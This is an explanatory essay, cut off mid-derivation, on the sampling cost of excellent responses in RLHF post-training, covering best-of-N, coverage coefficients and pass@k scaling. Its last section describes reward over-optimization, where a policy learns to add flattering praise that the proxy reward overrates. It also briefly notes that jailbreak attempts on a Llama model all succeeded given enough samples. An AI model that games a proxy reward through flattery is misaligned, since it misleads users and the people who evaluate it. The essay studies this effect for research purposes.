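# Why excellent responses are costly to sample from a base language model

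## What is sampled, and which responses count as excellent?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing (pre-training), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions in the way people want (post-training). Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers to a prompt, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make high-scoring answers more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, calls each complete answer sampled from the current model a rollout.

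Trainers need excellent answers to teach the scoring program how they differ from good ones, and to give the learning algorithm something worth reinforcing. If the model rarely writes an excellent answer, trainers have to generate many ordinary ones to get it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as a typical user request. Their team at OpenAI built the InstructGPT models in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a learned function that scores a response to a given prompt. In the last step, called reinforcement fine-tuning, the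 team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts to raise the scores of the model's responses.

### The base policy

Given the career prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

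$$\pi_0(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a policy is a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the model at the start of reinforcement fine-tuning. It may have only been pre-trained, or it may also have been trained by imitation, as in the InstructGPT work.

Any single response is very improbable. If each token in a 200-token list of career ideas had probability one half, the model would write that exact list with probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. The useful quantity is therefore the total probability of all excellent responses, which can be one in ten or one in a billion.

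Repeated draws are independent because each starts from the same prompt and weights and uses fresh random choices. If one answer in a thousand is excellent, the fiftieth draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being excellent, whatever came before. So the sampler doesn't improve over fifty draws the way a person usually improves over fifty drafts. The draws stop being independent if someone adds earlier answers to the prompt or updates the weights between draws.

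### From pairs of responses to a score

Suppose the base policy has produced two lists for the career prompt. One suggests a holiday, a hobby, more exercise, a mentor and a positive attitude. The other attaches a first step to each idea, such as asking a colleague to swap one stale task this month. A labeller picks the second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of turning such choices into a score, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Trainers look for the function $r$ that minimises

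$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. The term $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. If the winner's score is two points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss on the pair is 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round by two points, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so the training moves the scores apart in the right direction.

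The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the career prompt would change nothing, so no particular score marks an answer as good enough. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of the definitions above, makes the same point about the data, where the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown but every answer shown may be wrong. A reward model trained only on pairs of dull lists can rank dull lists, but its score for a brilliant list is an extrapolation.

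### What the training aims at

With a reward model in hand, the trainer looks for a new policy $\pi$ that earns high scores without moving far from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In practice the trainer averages this over many prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved, in units called nats. If a policy writes only answers whose probability it has multiplied by ten, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes each nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Korbak and Perez (2022)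 show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the objective drives the model towards a degenerate distribution.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof that only $\pi^{*}$ maximizes the objective. For each prompt, the objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the first term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$.

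To illustrate the formula with invented numbers for the career prompt, suppose 90% of the base policy's lists are ordinary (reward 0), 9.9% are good (reward 1), and 0.1% are excellent (reward 2).

| Answers | Base policy | Solution at β = 0.5 | Solution at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (reward 0) | 90% | 53.4% | 9.7% |
| Good (reward 1) | 9.9% | 43.4% | 58.2% |
| Excellent (reward 2) | 0.1% | 3.2% | 32.1% |

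A weaker penalty raises the share of excellent lists from one in a thousand to nearly one in three. But every figure in the right-hand columns is the base policy's figure multiplied by a factor and divided by a common total, so the solution only reweights responses the base policy can already produce. A response with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after reweighting. Korbak and Perez describe this as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

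A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some probability, so no answer is completely out of reach. An excellent answer with a base probability of $10^{-40}$ could become common if its reward exceeded the ordinary answer's by about $92\beta$. In the example above, where $\beta=0.5$, the reward gap would have to be about 46 points, but the excellent and ordinary answers differ by only two.

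Trainers also cannot compute the solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. They approximate it by sampling rollouts and adjusting the weights, so a type of answer that never appears in the rollouts gets no direct reinforcement. Reports from practice are consistent with this. *What Broke & Why* found that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training and found that more questions lost a verified success than gained one, at the sampling budgets used. Neither result follows from the formula, which describes the ideal end point rather than an actual training run.

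### Ways of getting responses

The simplest way to get a better answer from a fixed policy is best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. For example, a trainer might sample twenty career lists, score them all and keep the top one. If trainers then fine-tune the model on the answers they kept, the procedure is known as rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. The selected response can be no better than the best of the $N$ draws, and it is that good only if the scorer gives the best draw the highest score.

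Responses sampled from the model in training are on-policy. Responses from anywhere else are off-policy, such as a stronger model's career list, a human coach's list, or the model's own list after an editor has rewritten it. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the policy as it stands at the current update, but people who work with preference data also use the term for samples from a recent checkpoint of the same model, as the RLHF Book explains. By that looser definition, the comparison data for InstructGPT were on-policy, since most came from the imitation-trained models that the last stage of training then improved.

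The distinction matters because models differ in phrasing and layout, so a reward model trained on one model's answers may pick up cues that do not carry over to another's. Lambert regards on-policy preference data as particularly important for this reason, though he concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". If he is right, borrowing excellent answers from a better model to make up for a shortage has a drawback.

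### Two meanings of "excellent"

So far "excellent" has meant whatever the reward says it means. In arguments about rarity the word has two senses that behave quite differently.

"Excellent" can mean the top fraction of the base policy's own output, such as the best 1% of its lists for the career prompt. For any model and prompt, such responses exist and have a total probability of 1% by definition, ties aside. A weak model's best list in a hundred may still be five platitudes in a sensible order.

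"Excellent" can also mean meeting a fixed standard. A careers adviser might require that every idea suit someone who cannot afford to resign, that each come with a first step, and that the list address the possibility that the problem is exhaustion rather than boredom. This standard does not determine how often the base policy meets it, so one model might do so in a third of its answers and another in one out of ten million.

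Mathematics gives cleaner cases because an answer is right or wrong. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark built to test whether training takes a model beyond its base. It takes the problems a base model failed to solve and counts how many the trained version solves at pass@1024, meaning with at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. One 1.5-billion-parameter base model failed 115 of the problems. The best 1% of its attempts at each of those may have tidier derivations or later errors than the rest, but none is correct, so none is excellent by the fixed standard.

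"Excellent" can mean either in the top fraction of the base policy's responses or good enough to meet a fixed standard, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Responses in the top 1% are rare by definition, but the base policy can still produce them, so their rarity doesn't show that a stronger model is needed. That conclusion requires a fixed standard that the base policy hardly ever meets. If the base policy meets the standard half the time, the responses that qualify are not rare, even if everyone would call them excellent.

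### Generating a response and judging it

Finding an excellent answer takes two steps, and each requires its own resources. Someone must generate the candidates, and then a person or a judge model must evaluate them, because an excellent answer among a thousand candidates is no use until it is identified.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of generating and judging replies for a dataset of everyday helpfulness conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations, each with two candidate replies, for a total of $15.56. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the replies in the 105,882 pairs that remained after filtering, voting 32 times on each pair, for $1,052.67, or 68 times as much. The repeated votes account for most of the gap, but even a single vote cost about twice as much as generating a pair, because the judge was the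 larger model and wrote nearly 400 tokens per vote. These figures use commercial rates from mid-2026, with a similar model's price used in place of the generator's, and the proportions would change with a larger generator or longer answers.

Human judgement costs far more. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 per human-labelled example, against about one cent for a synthetic one, including its 32 votes. They calculated the human figure by dividing an older project's reported crowdworker bill by the number of examples, so it covers only labour. The price of machine labelling has been falling. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a single preference label on summaries of Reddit posts at six cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a human, while Banerjee and colleagues paid two cents for a pair of the same kind of summary and all 32 votes. The price of human time is harder to reduce. In the data behind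 *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute for each plain judgement, and about five minutes more when they also explained their reasoning. At the faster speed, judging a thousand career lists would take about 16 hours of steady reading. Commercial labelling is sold in larger units, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at roughly half a million dollars.

When a program can check the answer, generating responses takes more effort than judging them. In one stage of the training that *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes, computing the rewards took about eleven seconds (0.003 hours) over 150 steps. In the next stage, which used longer chains of reasoning, generation took 81% of the time of each step for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also finds that generation can take up most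 of the time in a training step, and that its share grows with the length of the responses. So when excellent answers are rare, finding them mainly takes more computing in mathematics, but more judgement for the career prompt, which no program can mark right or wrong.

### The claim

In *Chasing the Tail* (September 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model for post-training must above all be accurate among the best responses, the high-reward tail, and so needs examples from there. They call sampling the base model for these examples "extremely sample inefficient", because the wanted responses lie in a low-probability tail. They later add that such samples are rare under the base model by definition, and that this "essentially forces us to use off-policy data".

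The paper uses both senses of "excellent". Its theorem ranks responses within the base policy's own output, which is the top-fraction sense, while its experiments take their "great" responses from stronger models, which is closer to a fixed standard. Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling excellent responses is inefficient because responses in the tail are rare by definition. They report no measurement of how many draws from their base model one excellent response would take, or of how much work it would take to pick that response out.

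## How many draws does one excellent response cost?

Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's responses to some prompt that count as excellent. Because draws are independent, the number of draws $T$ up to and including the first success follows a geometric distribution:

$$\Pr(T>n)=(1-p)^n,\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac1p$$

The sampler always makes at least one draw. With probability $1-p$ that draw fails and the sampler must start over, so the expected number of draws satisfies $\mathbb{E}[T]=1+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[T]=1/p$.

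Individual searches vary widely around that mean. If one career list in a hundred is excellent, the average search takes 100 draws, but half of all searches end by the 69th draw and one in twenty runs past the 298th. A trainer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs about $3/p$ draws, the smallest $n$ for which $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$. Collecting $k$ excellent responses takes $k/p$ draws on average.

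Take a preference dataset with 5,000 prompts and two responses to each. The cost depends on how good both responses must be, measured against the base policy's own output:

| Both responses come from | Average draws per prompt | Draws for 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the output | 2 | 10,000 |
| The top 1% | 200 | 1 million |
| The top 0.1% | 2,000 | 10 million |

These averages assume a sampler that stops at the second success on each prompt. If a trainer instead draws 200 responses for every prompt, only about 60% of the prompts will yield at least two from the top 1%. Raising that to 95% takes about 470 draws per prompt.

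At the rates Banerjee and colleagues paid, a million short conversational replies cost roughly $75 to generate. One person, spending just under a minute on each, would need about eight working years to judge them all.

### What the best of N draws is worth

The table shows how many draws it takes to reach a given quality. We can also calculate the quality to expect from a fixed number of draws, as in best-of-$N$ sampling. A response's rank $u$ is the share of the base policy's output that it beats, so for a random draw $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. $N$ random points cut this range into $N+1$ pieces of equal average length, so the highest point is on average at $N/(N+1)$. The best of 99 draws is therefore at the 99th percentile on average, and the best of 999 is at the 99.9th.

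Ranks say nothing about how much better the response is. For that one needs the distribution of the reward, and the usual assumption is a normal (bell-shaped) curve:

| $N$ | Average rank of the best draw | Average reward, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
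| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 3.9 | 8.2 |

The first 15 extra draws raise the reward by about 1.8 standard deviations. The 9,000 draws between 1,000 and 10,000 raise it by 0.6.

The last column treats best-of-$N$ as a policy in its own right and measures how far it has moved from the base policy. The best of $N$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^N$. Best-of-$N$ therefore multiplies the base probability of a response at rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

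$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The calculation assumes that responses never tie and that no single response has substantial probability. If either assumption fails, the formula overstates the divergence.

Best-of-$N$ uses this movement efficiently. If rewards are normally distributed, the ideal policy for the training objective shifts the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape, and a shift of $d$ standard deviations takes $d^2/2$ nats of movement. With the 3.6 nats that best-of-100 uses, the ideal policy would gain 2.7 standard deviations, while best-of-100 gains 2.5. However, best-of-100 needs a hundred draws for every response. These gains assume that the scorer ranks the draws correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that further draws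 can do harm if incorrect responses outscore correct ones in the upper tail.

The same bell curve gives the average number of draws needed to reach a fixed standard. A standard three standard deviations above the base policy's mean takes 741 draws, one at four takes about 32,000, and one at five takes about 3.5 million. Raising the base policy's mean by one standard deviation, with the same spread, would reduce the draws needed for the four-deviation standard from about 32,000 to 741. Modest improvements to the base policy can therefore save far more draws than any plausible increase in the sampling budget could add.

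Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined how closely real rewards follow a normal distribution in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, finish each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, and scored the results with a reward model. The bulk of each score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail followed a normal curve closely. They report the same pattern for other prompts and models.

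When the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, a trainer can use a few draws to predict the best of many. Suppose a trainer draws 100 career lists and the ten best have an average score of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and its standard deviation is 0.41 times that of the whole distribution. The fitted distribution therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.49 and a mean of about 2.15. The expected best of 1,000 draws is then $2.15+3.24\times0.49$, or about 3.7, compared with 3.4 for the best of 100. The trainer can decide whether the expected gain of 0.3 points justifies 900 more draws before generating them.

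Li and colleagues prove that the error of such a prediction is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log N/m}$, where $m$ is the number of draws already taken and $N$ is the number being forecast. Forecasting for 10,000 draws instead of 1,000 therefore increases the error by only about 15%. But the proof assumes a normal tail, and 5,000 scores can confirm this only for events at least as common as about one in a thousand. If one career list in a million used a different and much better approach, the first 5,000 scores would probably not reveal it. The scores also come from a reward model, so a normal tail in the scores does not establish a normal tail in quality.

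### From one prompt to many

Trainers work with thousands of prompts, and the share of responses that are excellent by a fixed standard varies from prompt to prompt. If one response in ten is excellent on an easy prompt and one in a thousand on a hard prompt, finding an excellent response takes an average of 10 draws for the easy prompt and 1,000 for the hard one, for a mean of 505. Estimating from the average success rate, about 0.05, would give only 20 draws per prompt. With 20 draws for each, a trainer would find an excellent response to the easy prompt 88% of the time and to the hard prompt 2% of the time.

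Theorists therefore average the cost instead of the success rate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define

$$C(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. This is the coverage coefficient, and a smaller value is better. For the two prompts above it is 505. The coefficient also has a worst-case form, the largest ratio between the probability that a target policy $\pi^\star$ gives a response and the probability that the base policy gives it:

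$$C_\infty(\pi_0)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If the target policy produces only excellent responses and keeps their relative frequencies, the ratio on each prompt is $1/p$, and the worst case for the two prompts is 1,000.

The worst-case form needs care because it depends on the choice of target. Suppose the target always answers the career prompt with one particular 200-token list, to which the base policy gives a probability of $6\times10^{-61}$. The ratio is then above $10^{60}$, even though the trainer would have been happy with many other excellent lists, and one draw in ten might produce one of them.

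The mean form leads to a guarantee for best-of-$N$. The procedure misses on a prompt only if all $N$ draws miss, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. That is at most $e^{-pN}$, which in turn is less than $1/(pN)$. Averaged over prompts, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{no excellent response in } N \text{ draws})\;\le\;\frac{C(\pi_0)}{N}$$

With a coefficient of 505 and 5,050 draws per prompt, the bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 10%. The actual failure rate for the two prompts is 0.3%, so the bound can be very loose, but it holds for any mixture of easy and hard prompts.

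The coefficient again depends heavily on what counts as "best". If it means the top 1% of the base policy's own output, then $p$ is 0.01 on every prompt and the coefficient is 100 for every model, strong or weak. The coefficient can describe a model's quality only if the standard is fixed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the same formula but define the best response as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. They study methods that improve a model by sampling from it, with no outside judge, and ask how many draws such a method needs to find this response on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts.

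For the hardest families of models, the number of draws needed is at least proportional to the coefficient, and up to logarithmic factors it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the share of failures quadruples the draws. That limit applies to methods that take the same number of draws on every prompt. If they take enough for the hard prompts, they waste most of their draws on the easy ones. Huang and colleagues show that adjusting the number of draws to the prompt improves the dependence to $1/\epsilon$, so that halving the failures only doubles the draws.

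### How pre-training sets the price

The base policy gets most of its coverage from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers track this stage by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Coverage Principle* that a model with a lower loss does not necessarily need fewer draws.

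Their central quantity is the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution we want the trained model $\hat\pi$ to cover. If the profile at $N=100$ is 0.05, then 5% of responses drawn from $\pi$ are at least 100 times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed with on the order of $N$ draws. The profile contains more information than either coverage coefficient because it gives the size of the uncovered part for every $N$.

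The KL divergence between the same two distributions is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. Cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. The average only weakly limits how often the ratio is very large. The bound based on the divergence requires about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\epsilon}$ draws to reduce the share of failures to $\epsilon$. With a divergence of 2 nats and 10% failures allowed, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The divergence also tends to grow with response length, so doubling the length could square the number of draws.

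The bound is far too pessimistic. Suppose an outcome occurs once in a thousand cases. A training set of 500 cases has about a 60% chance of containing no instance of it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give the outcome zero probability. The model's KL divergence from the true distribution would be infinite, even though it misses only one case in a thousand.

The main theorem extends this to next-token prediction in general. For the model that fits its training text best, coverage improves with more data faster than cross-entropy does. The bound on coverage does not explicitly depend on response length, and it also tightens as $N$ grows. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of text. In a simplified model of that process, some dependence on length returns, but Chen and colleagues show that rescaling the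 gradients removes it.

They also trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task and tracked both measures. The divergence fell steadily throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. At large $N$, the coverage profile predicted success in $N$ attempts better than the divergence did, and selecting checkpoints by a coverage-based rule gave better ones than selecting by lowest divergence. A developer who chooses checkpoints by loss may therefore start reinforcement fine-tuning from a base policy that needs more draws than an earlier checkpoint would.

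Training can only pass on coverage that the text already has, so for the career prompt, the text must contain good career advice in some reasonable proportion. The proofs also assume that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the text's distribution exactly. No one can compute the coverage profile of a real model against real text, because the true probability of a passage is unknown, so developers have to draw samples and count the excellent ones.

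### Counting successes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and recorded pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The models are old, but several had only been pre-trained, so they are base policies in the strictest sense.

| Model | Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved within the full budget |
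|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MATH (mathematics word problems) | 0.27% | 57% in 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% in 10,000 |
| Pythia, eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% in 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software faults) | 15.9% | 56% in 250 |

Pythia's average success rate of 0.27% on MATH hides large differences between problems. If every problem had that rate, 10,000 attempts at each would almost certainly have solved them all, but 43% stayed unsolved. Likewise, Gemma-2B would have solved 86% of the programming problems if they all had the same success rate, but it solved 7.1%. The grading on MATH was also lenient, since an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning before it.

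The compute and price of each draw also vary by model. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its 70-billion-parameter counterpart with the same amount of compute, because it could make more attempts. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better for the same compute. On SWE-bench Lite, at 2024 prices, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while a single attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. So a model with a smaller $p$ may still cost less overall if each draw is cheap enough.

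On these curves, the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small, fell roughly as a power of $k$. This is surprising because the chance of failure on a single problem with success rate $p$ is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each problem separately and found the expected exponential fall. The power law appears only in the average, where a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates slow the decline.

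A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unsolved problems to about a tenth. Problems with high success rates are solved early, and those still unsolved after $k$ attempts mostly have success rates below about $1/k$. More generally, if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average failure rate requires a density of this form near zero. Attempts to break the safeguards of one Llama model were consistent with this. Every harmful prompt in the set succeeded within the budget of attempts, so success rates were not concentrated near zero,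 and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached a similar explanation by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitted to the data of Brown and colleagues, his model gives an exponent of about 0.35, which means that halving the number of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi shows that the curves also fit a rival model, in which the problems are alike but successive attempts become less independent, so the shape of the average curve can't distinguish the two. Other evidence favours the mixture of difficulties, since draws from a fixed policy are independent by construction and the curves for single problems are exponential.

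### Where the next draw should go

The coverage coefficient is the average of $1/p$. If success rates have a density proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, that average contains the integral of $p^{\,b-2}$, which is infinite when the exponent $b$ is 1 or less. On an actual benchmark with finitely many solvable problems, the average is finite, but the few hardest problems dominate it, and it tends to rise as the benchmark grows. The guarantee of $C/N$ is then almost useless to a trainer, even though the share of unsolved problems keeps falling as $N$ grows.

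In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A sampler that stays with each problem until it is solved eventually gets stuck on a very hard one, so the number of problems solved grows only as the 0.34th power of the number of attempts. By their calculation, doubling the number solved takes nearly eight times as many attempts. Their remedy, Reset and Discard, makes one attempt at every problem, drops the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. They prove that, for any number of attempts, this order solves at least as many problems on average as any other way of distributing independent attempts when nobody knows the difficulties in advance.

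The two-prompt example shows where the saving comes from. Imagine a very large pool of prompts, half easy ($p=0.1$) and half hard ($p=0.001$). Sampling each prompt until it yields an excellent response takes an average of 505 draws per success. Trying each prompt once and moving on takes about 20, the figure that was misleading earlier. That figure is correct when an excellent response to any prompt will do, but not when every prompt needs one.

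With the route that takes fewer draws, 99% of the excellent responses in the first round come from the easy prompts. The hard prompts still take a thousand draws each, and a trainer who needs them must eventually make those draws. A training dataset built from a fixed number of draws will therefore contain many excellent answers to easy questions and very few to hard ones.

On SWE-bench Lite, using the attempts that Brown and colleagues had published, Reset and Discard reached the same number of solved problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 81% of the problems after one round, while working through them one at a time solved 34% with the same number of attempts. Meir and colleagues simulated both orders from recorded attempts, so the comparison does not depend on luck in a single run. Excellent responses that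 are rare for one model can be routine for another. The two stronger models they tested on HumanEval, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, solved almost everything within a few rounds, which left too few unsolved problems to measure an exponent.

### Estimating a rate that is too small to see

A trainer would like to know $p$ before committing to millions of draws, but a small sample cannot measure it directly. If 100 draws contain no success, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. In general, $n$ failures in a row rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$. The Pythia models' 10,000 failures on each programming problem are consistent with a success rate of one in ten thousand or one in a trillion.

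Pooling results from many problems helps because the pattern across them tells us something about the problems with no successes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that success rates across a benchmark follow a beta distribution. They count successes and attempts on each problem, choose the beta distribution under which those counts are most probable, and average $1-(1-p)^k$ over it to predict pass@k at large $k$. In their main comparison, 10,000 attempts in total, spread over a benchmark of 100 to 200 problems, gave predictions close to the values measured with 10,000 attempts at every problem.

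Earlier methods did worse with the same data. The most common one draws a straight line through pass@k at small $k$ on logarithmic axes and extends it. Estimates at different $k$ come from the same draws, so their errors are not independent, and the slope may change at larger $k$. This method sometimes gave predictions above 100% of problems solved. The fitting method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts problems into bins by their observed success rate, consistently underestimated pass@k at large $k$.

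Kazdan and colleagues also send each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because another success on an easy problem adds little information about the tail. In simulations, this helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones. On the real benchmarks, they could not easily separate its effect from that of the better fit.

Even with unlimited data, the method's predictions depend on the assumed curve, because it settles on the beta distribution closest to the true distribution, which may not be a beta distribution. The reference data also contain only 10,000 attempts per problem, so the comparison cannot test predictions about success rates below one in 10,000. Developers with many users may care about much rarer events.

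The counts above come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each attempt, and from attempts to break safeguards. None covers a prompt like the career one. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) come closer with training experiments on instruction-following prompts, drawing only a few responses per prompt and extrapolating to the best of many. But they assume a normal upper tail, citing their earlier paper in support. Meir and colleagues exclude purely subjective tasks from their method's scope.

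A trainer could measure the success rate on the career prompt directly, but this would take a lot of the careers adviser's time. The relative error of an estimated rate is about one over the square root of the number of successes, so estimating the rate to within about a third takes ten excellent lists. If one list in a thousand meets the adviser's standard, the trainer would have to draw about 10,000 lists and the adviser would have to judge them all. At just under a minute each, the judging would take four working weeks for a single prompt.

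## Which responses must a reward model have seen?

If a trainer keeps training a policy to score higher on a reward model, the policy's answers usually end up worse. Suppose the reward model for career lists slightly overrates lists that open by praising the user. Early in training, the policy learns to add concrete first steps to its ideas, so both the score and the quality rise. Once those gains run out, the policy adds more praise, and the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is called reward over-optimization. The quality the trainer wants is the true reward, and the imperfect score used in its place is the proxy reward.

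Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under best-of-$N$ closely followed

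$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks.

These curves show how far a policy can move before quality falls, but not which of the proxy's errors cause the fall. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fall comes from the proxy's errors on the best responses.

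### Why errors near the top weigh more

Their main theorem assumes that the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the base policy's responses, so a response's reward equals its rank. It also assumes that the proxy scores have the same distribution, so the proxy can be wrong only about which response has which rank.

The ideal trained policy multiplies each base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the proxy score. Since the proxy scores are uniform, the trained policy's responses have this density at proxy rank $u$:

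$$w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

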